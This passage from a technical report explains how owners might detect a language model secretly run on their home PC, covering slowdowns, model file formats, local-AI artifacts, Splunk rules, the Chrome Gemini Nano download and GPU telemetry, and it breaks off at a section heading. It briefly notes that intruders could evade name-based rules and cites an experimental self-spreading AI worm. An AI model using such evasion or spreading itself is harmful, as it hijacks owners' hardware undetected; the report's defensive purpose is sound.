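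Other symptoms are less obvious. The owner may have to lower the quality of a game's textures, the images that cover its surfaces, so that they fit in the remaining video memory. When TechSpot did this on an 8 GB card, the game looked worse, and the 16 GB version of the card was still 45% faster at a higher texture setting. Some features may not work. Tom's Hardware has seen Nvidia's frame generation, which inserts extra frames to make motion smoother, fail on cards that were nearly out of memory. Some Linux users report that games crash when video memory runs out, because Nvidia's driver doesn't move their data to system memory as it does on Windows.

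Creative programs face the same limit. In 2017, the developer Van Lommel changed *Cycles*, Blender's 3D rendering engine, so that scenes too large for the graphics card's memory could also use system memory. Rendering was perhaps 20% to 30% slower when only image textures moved there, but could be 10 times slower when other data had to move as well. These figures are for large scenes on a card with no model running. A hidden model could take up enough of the card's memory that a smaller scene no longer fits, and an artist who had rendered that scene before could compare the render times.

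### Games tested beside a local model

The closest tests of a game and a language model sharing a home PC involve Nvidia's G-Assist. When the player presses a key and asks a question, the model answers using the same graphics card that runs the game. Nvidia warns of "a short dip in render rate" that lasts a few seconds.

Reviewers of the first version of Nvidia's G-Assist got very different results. Richard Devine tested it with three recent games on an RTX 5080 with 16 GB of memory for Windows Central's *NVIDIA Project G-Assist tested*. The frame rate often fell from triple to single digits, and in the worst cases the whole system locked up. Ars Technica measured a drop of only about 20% in *Baldur's Gate 3* at maximum settings, according to Chee (2025) in *NVIDIA Project G-Assist Is The Gaming-Centric Chatbot*. Nvidia has since cut the assistant's memory use by 40%, so the newer version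 may do less harm.

Any player would notice the frame rate falling to single digits. A drop of 20% is easier to miss, especially if it lasts only a few seconds and the player has no frame counter on the screen. A hijacked model that ran continuously would cause a longer slowdown, but a game that drops from 100 to a steady 80 frames per second may still look smooth. A player who checks the frame rate regularly has a better chance of spotting the change.

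### From a slow computer to a removed program

A slowdown helps only if the owner notices that something is wrong, suspects malware, finds the program responsible and removes it. Most of the figures concern how people first discover a problem and come from companies dealing with cryptojacking.

In May 2018, the polling company OnePoll surveyed 750 IT executives at British organizations with at least 250 employees. According to WeLiveSecurity (2018), 59% had found hidden mining on their systems at some point. Network monitoring uncovered 38% of cases, and slow devices led to the discovery of about one in six. CoinDesk's *30% of UK Firms Hit by Crypto Mining Malware in a Month* adds that employees reported about a third, but doesn't say what they had noticed. Antivirus software found only 7% of cases, according to Finance Magnates' *Almost Two Thirds of UK IT Companies Have Been Crypto-Jacked*.

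If the employee reports and the slow devices were separate cases, people noticed about half of the known cases, so home users may be able to notice a miner without network monitoring. But the survey counted only miners that somebody found, so it can't show what share of victims notice one. Employees can also report a slow computer to an IT department, while most home users have to investigate it themselves.

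Security advice differs on how noticeable a miner is. Malwarebytes' *Cryptojackers growing in numbers and sophistication* (2022) argues that heavy processor use slows the system and typically leads owners to investigate, so criminals have a reason to keep the load low. In *Soaring energy bill, slow network. Are you a victim of cryptojacking?*, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) tells businesses that they won't readily notice a miner because it uses only a small part of the computer's power. Neither source gives data on what owners do, and both could be right about different miners. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) notes that some malware works only while the owner is away. A computer that runs normally whenever its owner uses it may therefore still be hijacked.

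Browser mining gives earlier evidence of whether people notice stolen computing power. *Truth in Web Mining* (2018) studied what miners embedded in websites earned and what they cost visitors. Those miners ran on the main processor, so the slowdown they caused is weak evidence of how a model on the GPU would affect a game. Many of the sites neither told visitors about the miner nor asked for consent, so someone with a slow computer had little reason to blame a web page. But closing the page usually stopped the mining, so an attentive visitor could have made the connection. Owners may not get that clue with a hijacked model, which needn't depend on anything they open or close.

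Owners can suspect malware only if they know that this kind of theft exists. In a survey by the security company Exabeam (2019), 57% of the organizations were unfamiliar with cryptojacking, even though it had been in the news for more than a year. Hijacked inference is newer, and home users have less reason than companies to follow security news.

Games also slow down for many harmless reasons, which most owners will reasonably consider first. *Testing NVIDIA's Project G-Assist* describes a racing game stuck at 15 frames per second. G-Assist gave only general advice and wrongly indicated that no frame limit was active. A manual check showed that the game's own limit had changed to 15, probably because of a driver update. An owner with a hijacked PC might similarly blame a recent update and could spend hours changing game settings before looking for malware.

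The responsible program is easier to find while the slowdown is happening. Task Manager and similar tools list the programs using the GPU and its memory, but a listed program isn't necessarily the cause. Devine knew that a language model was running and when it was answering. He still suspected that part of the slowdown came from the Nvidia overlay that G-Assist requires, and his test couldn't separate the two. An owner who doesn't know that a model is there has a harder task. The British survey shows how companies first learned of a miner, but not how often the person who noticed it also traced the program.

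Stopping a program doesn't remove it. When a PC Gamer reviewer closed G-Assist through Task Manager, it reopened immediately. G-Assist is legitimate software with an uninstall button, which an intruder's program is unlikely to have. An owner who ends a hijacked process may see a slow game speed up and assume the problem is solved, although the program can start again later and its model weights are still on the disk.

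## Model files on disk and their download

A hijacked model's weights stay on the disk when the program isn't running, so an owner or a security program can find them while the GPU is idle. But they are hard to distinguish from other large files, and from models that the owner or a trusted program put there.

### File size and download time

The size of a model file depends on the number of weights, which developers also call parameters, and the number of bits that store each one. A byte has eight bits, so:

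file size in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each takes up 8 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or 4.5 GB. At 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, it downloads in six minutes. A model with 70 billion parameters at the same precision is about 39 GB and takes almost an hour to download.

"Four-bit" models often use slightly more than four bits per weight, because the file also stores scaling factors and may keep some of the weights at higher precision. llama.cpp's *quantize*, a guide from the open-source project whose software runs models inside Ollama and many similar programs, lists actual sizes for Meta's Llama 3.1. They match the formula closely:

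| Parameters | Bits per weight | File size | Download at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.0 | 2.0 GB | 3 minutes |
| 8 billion | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes |
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.9 GB | 7 minutes |
| 8 billion | 16 | 16.1 GB | 21 minutes |
| 70 billion | 4.9 | 43.1 GB | 57 minutes |

Windows counts in slightly larger units, so it displays a 4.5 GB file as about 4.2 GB.

File size alone doesn't identify a model. A 4 GB file could hold 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, 4 billion at 8 bits each, or a film. Not every owner will notice the lost space, either. On a laptop with a 256 GB drive, the smaller model in the example above takes up less than 2% of the space and the larger one about 15%.

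The download is easier to miss because it happens only once. It might make a video call stutter or a web page load slowly for a few minutes, but game downloads and system updates can do the same, and many games are larger than either model. Owners are most likely to notice it on a connection with a monthly data limit, where an unexplained 39 GB could use up much of the allowance.

### Recognizing a model by its contents

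A model file can have any name, so its contents are better evidence of what it is. Software can check them against the structure of the common model formats.

According to the GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, every GGUF file must begin with the four bytes "GGUF". The format's version number comes next, followed by the numbers of tensors (blocks of weights) and metadata entries. The metadata must include the model's architecture, and it can also give the model's name, its author, its size and the person who quantized it. A list of the tensors follows, with the dimensions and number format of each, and then the weights themselves. Someone who finds an unexplained GGUF file can therefore often learn which model it is without running it.

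Checking more than the first four bytes reduces false matches, especially when searching an entire disk rather than the start of each file. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so a terabyte of random data would contain "GGUF" about 230 times. Very few of those matches would also be followed by a valid version number and plausible counts.

The other common format, safetensors, comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing models. Safetensors files have no fixed opening word. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that the first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is readable text listing every tensor with its type, shape and position. The header must start with an opening brace, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. Software can recognize the format by reading the length, checking for the brace and confirming that the header lists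 tensors.

The header also shows the model's size. For GPT-2, a small older model, it lists about 137 million 32-bit values, which come to 548 megabytes. Larger models are often split into several files. The original version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has four, so an owner who sorts a disk by file size may find several large files rather than one very large one.

Checks like these work only for formats that the person who wrote them knew about.

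### What Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp leave behind

The programs that run models create other files too. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined Ollama, LM Studio (a desktop program with a chat window) and llama.cpp, which people can also run on its own from the command line. He installed each on clean Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux virtual machines, and copied the entire disk before and after to see what had changed. He also sent each program ten prompts, some with unusual keywords, and then tried to recover them from the disk.

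| Program | Where the weights are | Other records | Prompts recovered from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Standard folder, with names made of long codes | Server log of model loading and requests; history of typed prompts | All typed prompts, but not the answers |
| LM Studio | Standard folder, with the publisher and model in the path | Complete chats; monthly server logs; separate record of requests from other programs | All prompts and answers |
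| llama.cpp | Wherever the user put them | Command history kept by the operating system | Prompts included in the launch command, but none typed afterward |

Ollama's codes are hashes, which software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so an investigator can match a file to a known model. A small text file called a manifest records which hashes belong to which model. LM Studio can keep some information about a model after the user deletes its weights.

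Murtuza wrote for investigators who have seized a suspect's computer, and he assumed that the suspect was not an expert at hiding evidence. In a hijacking, the owner is the victim and an intruder gives the instructions, which changes which records are useful. The intruder would probably send requests from another program rather than type them on the victim's keyboard, and Ollama's prompt history doesn't include such requests. LM Studio records them, but an intruder has little reason to use a program designed around a chat window. llama.cpp has no window and leaves the fewest traces of the three.

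The logs are more useful when an outsider misuses a model server that the owner set up, because the model files are then not evidence of misuse. Ollama's server log can show when requests arrived, and LM Studio's logs can include the network addresses of other devices that sent requests. Requests from an unfamiliar address at three in the morning would be much stronger evidence than a model file. An empty log is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because anyone who controls the computer can delete the log.

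### How published detection rules work

Companies can search their computers' activity logs for signs of local models. Splunk's *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* has three rules for doing this in Splunk's log-analysis software. The rules target "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. An intruder who installed the same AI tools could also trigger the rules.

The rules cover Windows computers and need detailed logging. Most of it can come from Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records events such as a program starting or a file appearing. Each computer sends its records to a central system, which puts them into a common format. Each rule then searches the records for names on a list. Splunk leaves the rules off by default. Once a company turns them on, each rule runs every hour and searches an hour of records. The results go to an analyst for review and don't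 raise an alert on their own.

**New files.** Splunk's rule *LLM Model File Creation* uses file-creation events from Sysmon (event 11) or similar data from EDR software. It selects files whose names end in .gguf or .safetensors, along with Ollama's configuration files and some of the software libraries that run models. It then excludes files whose names suggest they are probably something else, such as documents or pictures. For each remaining file, it lists the computer, user, location and size.

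The rule checks only the file's name, not its opening bytes. It depends on a record of the file's creation, so it can't detect a model saved before logging began. An ordinary Ollama download may not match, because Ollama names weight files after their hashes, but the rule could still detect the installation through Ollama's libraries or configuration files.

Splunk's detection rule *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution* searches records of program launches, which can come from Sysmon, Windows itself or EDR software. It checks each program's name against a list of 11, including those of Ollama and LM Studio. It also checks the name the developer stored inside the program, the full command that started it, and the program that launched it. If the command mentions a well-known AI library, it can reveal a model running inside a general-purpose tool such as Python. The rule labels each match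 with the software it probably belongs to.

**Name lookups.** Before a program can connect to a website, the computer has to look up the site's numerical address. Sysmon's event 22 records the lookup and the program that made it. Splunk's *Local LLM Framework DNS Query* searches these records for sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and Ollama, and for cloud services such as OpenAI. It leaves out lookups by web browsers, because people visit these sites for many ordinary reasons. A match shows that a program looked up the site, but not that it downloaded anything. If the site belongs to a cloud service, there may be no local model.

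Splunk expects all three rules to flag harmless activity. Developers and researchers download models for their work, and other applications install or run them in the background. The launch rule can also match unrelated programs with similar names, such as a backup program with "llama" in its title. Splunk advises companies to list their approved software and users, exclude known test machines, and compare an employee's activity with that of colleagues before treating a match as an incident.

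No published figures show how often the rules are wrong. Splunk tests them by replaying recorded logs, and its *Local Llms* provides recordings from a lab session in November 2025. Passing such a test shows that a rule can find a known example, but it doesn't measure the rule's false positive rate in a real company or the share of hijacked computers it would miss.

### Why the rules mostly find ordinary installations

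The rules depend on names that well-known programs use by default. A standard installation of Ollama or LM Studio uses several of them. A criminal who builds software for hijacking has no particular reason to use any of these names, and might store the weights in a different format, run them with a custom program and download them from a server that isn't on any list.

Other companies' rules can have the same limitation. Elastic's *Ollama DNS Query to Untrusted Domain*, for example, applies only to a program with Ollama's name. It is still better for finding misuse than a rule that treats the mere presence of Ollama as suspicious, because it checks whether Ollama is contacting a site outside a list of expected ones.

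Some intruders would use existing software rather than write their own. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues, for example, had to set up model software on each new GPU machine. Rules like Splunk's would be more likely to detect an AI agent that relied on popular public tools than a criminal group with its own program.

Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense* also suggests looking for very large files, heavy memory use and bursts of disk activity as a model loads. These signs don't depend on names, so they could also apply to purpose-built software. But games, video editors and backups can produce them too, so a defender who relies on them has many more harmless cases to examine.

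### The Chrome case

For some users, Google's Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, a small language model that can help with writing and detect scams. The weights take up about 4 GB in a file called weights.bin. These downloads have been an unplanned test of whether people notice a model file.

*Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a May 2026 That Privacy Guy article by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff, describes how he found the file. On April 23, he created a new Chrome profile on a Mac to test websites automatically. Software controlled the browser, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse in that profile. On April 29, he checked the profile's disk usage during a routine cleanup and found the model.

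Hanff worked out what had happened from the Mac's log of file changes. On April 24, Chrome created a folder for the model, unpacked the weights about eight minutes later, and moved them to their final location six minutes after that. The process took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome had shown no permission request, which Hanff argued broke European privacy law. He also cited reports from Windows users that their copies had returned after they deleted them.

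The post drew wide attention, including coverage in Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome silently downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission*. In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, a reporter describes finding the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a coworker's laptop. The file appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. When the reporter deleted the folder from the first Mac, the file came back within minutes.

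Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model supports security features without sending users' data to the cloud. Chrome removes the model automatically when a device runs low on resources. In February 2026, Google began introducing a setting that removes the model and prevents further downloads.

Engadget noted that Hanff appeared to have missed this setting. But not everyone had it yet. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* found it on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome. The article added that Google's guidance for developers recommends telling users how long such downloads will take.

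*Chrome nie zje już cennej pamięci. Google da wybór* (Spider's Web, 2026) reported in June that Google was working on a version of Chrome that would download the model only once someone used an AI feature. Chrome still wouldn't ask for permission, so a person could start the download by accident. In August, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google's help page now listed about 20 GB of free space and an unmetered internet connection as requirements. The installed model still took up about 4 GB.

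### Did people notice?

The case shows that a multi-gigabyte model can arrive on many computers long before it becomes a public issue. Some owners noticed the file and had discussed it in online forums for over a year before Hanff's post. Hanff, who investigates software for a living, found it only because he happened to check his disk five days after the file arrived.

The evidence doesn't show that nearly everyone missed the file for two years. Google hasn't published how many computers had the model at any given time, and Hanff believes that the rollout became much larger in 2026. No one surveyed Chrome users either. Some may have found the file, recognized the browser's folder and decided that it was harmless, so they would have had no reason to write about it.

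The file was also easy to overlook. Chrome installs the model only on computers with plenty of free space and removes it when space runs short, so people who are short of space, and therefore most likely to check their disks, are the least likely to have it. According to Hanff, most of the features that use the model are in menus that few people open. On many computers, then, it may do little work and cause no noticeable heat or slowdown. An owner would have more reason to investigate a hijacked model that answers requests all day.

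An owner who investigated could identify Chrome's file fairly easily, because it was in a familiar program's folder and other people had already described it. A criminal's file might lack both clues. The Chrome case is therefore better evidence about whether people notice missing disk space than about whether they would recognize a hijacking.

### Legitimate models weaken the evidence

Language models were unusual on home computers a few years ago, but now a browser may install one without the owner knowing. Apple and Microsoft also include small language models with their operating systems on some computers, and gamers can install Nvidia's G-Assist. Hobbyists download models to chat, write code or generate pictures.

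No reliable count of these models exists. The title of Hamilton (2026), *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs*, gives only an order of magnitude. On That Privacy Guy, Hanff used hypothetical figures of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion Chrome devices (about 3%, 15% and 30% of the browser's users) to estimate the environmental impact of the downloads. These figures aren't measurements. For hobbyists, the count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet gives some sense of scale, but it leaves out everyone who runs Ollama privately.

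Even the lowest of Hanff's figures would make a model file weak evidence of hijacking. If 100 million computers had Chrome's model and criminals had placed models on 10,000 others, the harmless files would outnumber the criminal ones by 10,000 to 1. The imbalance may be especially large among powerful computers. Hanff reports that Chrome checks the processor, memory and graphics hardware before it downloads the model, and an intruder would want much the same hardware to run inference.

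Splunk's three rules wouldn't flag Chrome's model, because the rule for new files doesn't list the name weights.bin and the other two exclude Chrome. This spares analysts many harmless matches, but it relies on the assumption that Chrome is safe. An intruder could still misuse a legitimate model, as Lucas showed.

A model file is more informative once the owner has ruled out the usual explanations. Its folder, creation date and the program that wrote it may connect it to something the owner installed. The owner can check whether the file belongs to Chrome by turning off "On-device AI" in the browser's system settings, which should remove Chrome's model and keep it from returning, according to Kerns. If a file with a GGUF header remains on a computer where nobody has installed AI software, the owner has a good reason to find out which program put it there.

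## What the operating system and GPU driver record

A model file shows only that a computer could run a model. To find out whether it does, an owner can check GPU telemetry, the readings of load, memory, power and temperature that the operating system and GPU driver provide. Some of these readings also identify the program using the GPU. Most are lost within about a minute unless someone has arranged to save them.

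### From the chip to the screen

Sensors on the graphics card measure power and temperature. The driver, the software that lets the operating system control the card, collects the readings and passes them to monitoring programs. The power readings cover the whole card, so they can't show how many watts a single program uses.

Load and memory readings for each program come from the software that divides up the GPU's time and memory. On Windows, this software is part of the operating system. A scheduler decides which program gets the GPU next, and a memory manager controls the memory the GPU uses (Pronovost, 2017, *GPUs in the task manager*). Task Manager, Windows' built-in monitoring program, takes its figures directly from these two components, so it covers programs that use Nvidia's CUDA, as much inference software does, as well as games that use Microsoft's DirectX. It also works with AMD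 and Intel GPUs.

### What "utilization" measures

GPU utilization is the most prominent figure in most monitoring tools, and it is easy to misread. Nvidia defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a piece of code that runs on the GPU) was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the card.

Utilization measures how much of the time the GPU is busy, so a kernel that uses a small part of the chip counts as much as one that uses all of it.

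This is why decode can show high utilization at moderate power. A kernel is running almost all the time, so utilization is close to 100%, even though the arithmetic units are often waiting for data. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the RTX 4090 drew 60% of its rated power during decode.

High GPU utilization at moderate power is consistent with a language model generating text, but other work limited mainly by memory speed, including some kinds of cryptocurrency mining, can produce the same pattern.

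Nvidia also reports memory utilization, which is the percentage of time the card spent reading or writing its memory, not the percentage of memory in use. A model waiting for a request can fill most of a card's memory while memory utilization is near zero, so an owner looking for a loaded model needs the number of gigabytes in use instead.

Short bursts of work are harder to interpret. In *GPU utilization*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of an RTX 5080 describes readings that jumped between about 0% and 100% during various AI tasks. Nvidia's definition allows any value in between, so the work may have kept stopping and starting. The reading also depends on the length of the sample. If a card spends 41 milliseconds processing a prompt and is otherwise idle, utilization is about 4% over a full second but about 25% over a sixth of a second.

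Power readings can also miss short bursts. According to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, the standard power reading on RTX 30 series and newer cards is an average over one second, so a very short prefill barely affects it. Nvidia also offers an instantaneous reading, but it would show the prefill only if a program took it during that phase.

*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes counters on some newer chips that measure how much of the GPU's processing hardware is active, not just whether anything is running. They add up activity continuously, so they don't miss brief spikes between readings. Support began with Hopper, a generation of data center chips from 2022, so many home cards lack these counters.

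### What Task Manager shows

Task Manager is the easiest place for a Windows user to start. It needs no installation or administrator rights, and it normally updates about once a second.

A GPU has several parts, called engines, that can work at the same time. One handles 3D graphics, for example, while others copy data or decode video. Task Manager uses the busiest engine as its overall figure, according to Pronovost, because an average would show a game that fully occupied one of ten engines as 10%. The Processes tab does the same for each program and names the engine in another column. The engine's name can help rule out that a program is running a model, since a program that uses only the video decoding engine is probably playing or converting a video.

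The Performance tab has a graph for each engine but displays only four by default. If a hidden model is using a different engine, the owner can select that engine from a menu.

The Details tab shows each program's GPU memory use after the owner adds the columns. "Dedicated GPU memory" is the program's share of the memory on the graphics card. "Shared GPU memory" is ordinary system memory that the GPU is using. Windows lets the GPU use up to half of the system memory, or 8 GB on a PC with 16 GB. If a model is too big for the card, the owner may see dedicated memory nearly full and several gigabytes of shared memory in use.

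These columns can make the wrong program look suspicious. When two programs share a piece of video memory, Windows counts it for both. Two Windows components, dwm.exe and csrss.exe, help draw other programs' windows and therefore seem to use much more memory than they need themselves. An owner who sorts the list by memory may find one of them near the top even when nothing is wrong.

The figures can also be wrong. Microsoft's *GPU process memory counters report incorrect values* describes a fault in Windows 10 that makes programs appear to take more and more video memory without releasing it. A reader who commented on Pronovost's article saw about 66 GB listed for a video program on a card with 4 GB. The Performance tab showed 0.3 GB for the whole card, which the reader thought was correct. Comparing a program's figure with the Performance tab's total is a quick way to spot this error.

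### Nvidia's tools and the missing memory figures

Nvidia's driver includes a library called NVML, which other programs can use to read the card's utilization, memory, power, temperature and fan speed. It also includes nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML that displays these readings as text. An ordinary user can take most readings, but changing the card's settings usually requires administrator rights.

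The fan reading is the speed the card has requested, as a percentage of a maximum. According to Nvidia, the reading will still show the requested speed if the fan is blocked from turning.

The nvidia-smi tool also lists the programs using the GPU. It marks those that do general computation with a C, those that draw graphics with a G, and those that do both with C+G. An unfamiliar program marked C is a good place to start. But some inference software uses graphics interfaces such as Vulkan, so the owner should check the whole list.

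On a Windows home PC, this list usually has no memory figures. In the forum post *NVML problems for windows Not available in WDDM driver model*, a developer tried to read them on an RTX 2080 Ti and got "not available" for every program, though the same request worked on Linux. The figures are missing because Windows, not Nvidia's driver, manages video memory when the card runs in WDDM mode, the normal mode for a card with a display attached. Nvidia's driver can report the total but not each program's share. Task Manager can show each program's share because it gets the figures from Windows.

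An owner of an Nvidia card on Windows therefore needs both Task Manager and nvidia-smi. Task Manager can show that a particular program holds 6 GB of video memory, and nvidia-smi can show that the card is drawing 115 watts. If several programs are using the GPU, neither tool can show how much of that power each program uses.

### AMD, Intel, Linux and Mac

On Windows, AMD's and Intel's graphics software can show load, memory use, power and temperature for the whole card, though the available readings depend on the card model. Owners can check individual programs in Task Manager.

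Linux has a common format for GPU readings, so the same monitoring tool can work with different manufacturers' hardware. Intel's and AMD's drivers both support it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *DRM client usage stats*, a driver can report how long each program has kept each GPU engine busy, in billionths of a second, and how much memory the program uses. Most of these readings are optional, so what an owner sees depends on the driver. The format has no fields for power or temperature, which many drivers report separately.

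The Linux format can also include the number of clock cycles the GPU completed, which helps show how fast the GPU ran while it was busy. Busy time alone doesn't show this. OpenBMC's *drm usage stats* reproduces a sample from a graphics test on a GPU with a top speed of 800 megahertz. The GPU completed about 1.15 billion cycles in 1.73 seconds of busy time, an average of 665 megahertz, or about 83% of its top speed.

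On a Mac, Activity Monitor can show each program's share of GPU use. Macs with Apple's own chips have no separate video memory, so a model's weights take up memory that all programs share. The command-line tool powermetrics also reports the GPU's power draw but requires administrator rights.

| Tool | Load | Memory | Power and temperature | How often | Rights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Manager, Windows | Each program | Each program, in optional columns | Temperature on many cards, no watts | About every second | Ordinary user |
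| nvidia-smi, Windows | Whole card | Whole card | Both | Once, or repeatedly (every 5 seconds by default) | Ordinary user |
| nvidia-smi, Linux | Whole card; each program on some cards | Each program | Both | Same; every second for each program's load | Ordinary user |
| Linux common format | Each program, if the driver supports it | Each program, if the driver supports it | Neither | Whenever a tool asks | Administrator for other users' programs |
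| Activity Monitor, Mac | Each program | Each program's total memory | Neither | Every few seconds | Ordinary user |
| powermetrics, Mac | Whole GPU | None | GPU power | Every 5 seconds by default | Administrator |

Nvidia's utilization figure covers one second at most, so a tool that reads it every five seconds misses at least four seconds between readings. A short inference request could start and finish in that time, though the model's weights would probably still be in video memory at the next reading.

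### What an owner can still find the next day

All the tools in the table show what is happening now. Task Manager's graphs go back only about a minute. An owner who hears the fans at night and checks the computer in the morning may find that the program has already stopped.

Windows keeps one long-term record of what programs do, through the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM), introduced in Windows 8. According to Binalyze's *SRUM*, it records programs' use of resources, network traffic and energy. ElcomSoft's *Analyzing the Windows SRUM Database* gives the usual storage time as up to 30 days, while Binalyze's article gives up to 60, and both say the period is adjustable. Restarting the computer doesn't erase the record.

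The Windows System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM) doesn't appear to store GPU use by program. Published descriptions of it cover processor time, disk activity, network traffic and estimated energy use, but not GPU time or video memory. The energy estimates might reflect some GPU work, but an owner couldn't tell from them which program had used the graphics card.

The record could still help to find a hijacked model because it includes how much network traffic each program used and how much data it read from disk. If a program downloaded a 4.5 GB model two weeks ago, SRUM may show several gigabytes of traffic under that program's name. Loading the weights from disk might also leave a trace. Velociraptor's *Digging into the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM)* (2019) explains that the simplest way to see part of this record is Task Manager's App History tab, which shows processor time and network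 traffic. Investigators use special software to read the rest because Windows normally keeps the database locked.

Macs provide even less information. On Mac laptops, Activity Monitor can show each app's average energy impact over the past 12 hours, but this is a relative score for the whole app, with no separate figure for the GPU. Linux distributions for home users don't normally keep a history of GPU use by program either. An ordinary home computer therefore doesn't appear to keep a record of which programs used the GPU over several days.

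An owner who is already suspicious can create such a record:

- **Performance Monitor**, another program included with Windows, can save each program's GPU load and memory to a file at regular intervals.
- **Event Tracing for Windows** can record individual pieces of GPU work, including when they started and which program sent them. An administrator has to start the recording, and the files grow so quickly that it suits minutes of investigation better than days.
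- **Nvidia's accounting mode** keeps figures for each program that does general computation, even after the program ends. It works only on supported cards, and an administrator has to turn it on. When its list is full, new entries replace the oldest ones.
- **Nvidia's logging service for Linux** saves readings for the whole card every 10 seconds by default. It is experimental, works on only some home cards and requires administrator rights.

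None of these can recover what happened before the owner turned it on. However, NVML can report the total energy the card has used since the driver last started. An owner could note the total at bedtime and again in the morning, using a monitoring program that displays it. An RTX 5090 that idles at 30 watts for eight hours uses 0.24 kWh, or 0.56 kWh if it runs a model at 353 watts for one of those hours. The extra energy shows that the card did some work, but not which program was responsible. Not all cards provide the total, and restarting the computer resets it.

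An intruder with full control of the computer could alter any of these records, but not the reading on a plug-in power meter.

### Reading an imagined log

Suppose the owner of a desktop with an RTX 4060 Ti hears the fans several nights in a row. Before going to bed, the owner sets Performance Monitor to record each program's GPU use and nvidia-smi to save the card's power draw. The log contains an unfamiliar program with no open window. Each row below is a one-minute average. The numbers are invented, but the power figures during inference are in the range Zähl and colleagues measured on this card.

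| Time | Video memory held by the program | GPU utilization | Power draw of the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Not running | 0% | 12 W |
| 02:10 | 6.0 GB | 0% | 19 W |
| 02:20 | 6.0 GB | 97% | 118 W |
| 02:30 | 6.0 GB | 0% | 19 W |
| 02:40 | 6.0 GB | 98% | 115 W |
| 02:50 | 6.0 GB | 98% | 116 W |
| 03:00 | 6.0 GB | 0% | 19 W |

The memory column is the most informative. Between 02:00 and 02:10 the program took 6 GB, and it kept all 6 GB while the GPU was idle. That fits a model with about 5 GB of weights and another 1 GB reserved for its cache and working data. An owner who checked only utilization at 02:30 would have thought the computer was doing nothing.

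The bursts look more like a program responding to requests as they arrive than like a miner. During them, utilization is almost 100%, but the card draws well under its rated power of about 160 watts, as it might when a model is writing text. These readings are one-minute averages, so they can't distinguish reading a prompt from writing an answer.

The lack of a window is weaker evidence. It rules out an ordinary game or editor on the desktop, but many harmless programs also run in the background.

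The log doesn't show whether the program is a language model or who sent it work. The owner can right-click the program in Task Manager and open its folder, which may show who made it, and there may be a large model file nearby. Resource Monitor, another Windows tool, can show which files and network connections the program is using. If the same outside address contacted the program just before each burst, the case for hijacking would be much stronger.

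### Harmless programs with the same pattern

Several ordinary programs could produce a log like this one:

- Ollama or LM Studio, if the owner installed it earlier and another program or device in the house is sending it requests
- an assistant such as Nvidia's G-Assist, or another application with a built-in model
- a photo program that recognizes faces or sorts pictures while the computer is idle
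- software that transcribes recordings or improves the quality of old videos
- an image generator working through a queue
- a 3D render that the owner started from the command line
- a volunteer computing project such as Folding@home, which uses home computers for medical research

The first two are the hardest to distinguish from a hijacked model because the GPU is doing the same kind of work. No reading of load, memory or power can show whether the owner agreed to that work. Researchers have trained classifiers on similar readings to recognize miners, but a classifier that recognized inference perfectly would still flag the owner's chatbot.

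The time of day can rule out some explanations for GPU activity. Blurring the background of a video call uses an AI model, but it would not explain activity while everyone is asleep. Photo sorting and volunteer computing are more likely then, because many such programs wait until the owner is away.

### Inference that GPU readings miss

If a model runs on the computer's main processor, the GPU readings may not change. The owner would instead see a program using much of the processor and several gigabytes of system memory, which Task Manager and Activity Monitor show for each program.

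Many newer PCs also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed to run AI models with little power. GPU tools such as nvidia-smi don't monitor it. Task Manager's Processes tab didn't show which programs were using it either until the updates of May and June 2026, which added this only on some newer devices, according to Microsoft's *Task Manager features for visibility into AI workloads* (2026).

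Task Manager's new optional columns show how busy each program keeps the NPU and how much memory it uses for NPU work, according to the Windows IT Pro Blog's *Windows 11 Task Manager features for visibility into AI workloads*. Most NPUs have no memory of their own, so the shared memory column is the one to check. The program's name may not help much. For example, one program in the blog post appears only as Python, a general-purpose programming tool.

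Task Manager can also label work as "GPU – Neural" when it runs on special AI circuits in some new graphics chips. A model can run without the label appearing, because many AI programs use the GPU's ordinary circuits instead. On a laptop, the NPU produces much less heat and fan noise than the GPU does for the same work, so the owner may have little reason to open Task Manager.

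## Detectors tested on GPU mining and how they fit inference

An owner who logs GPU activity still has to work out what caused it. A few research groups have automated this step for cryptocurrency mining. Their software compares a GPU's activity with that of known miners and harmless programs, and flags activity that looks like mining. None of these groups tested hijacked inference on home PCs, so their results apply to it only where models and miners load a GPU in similar ways.

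A detector's detection rate is the share of miners it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both are needed to judge performance, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every miner but also flag every harmless case.

### Why mining is easy to recognize

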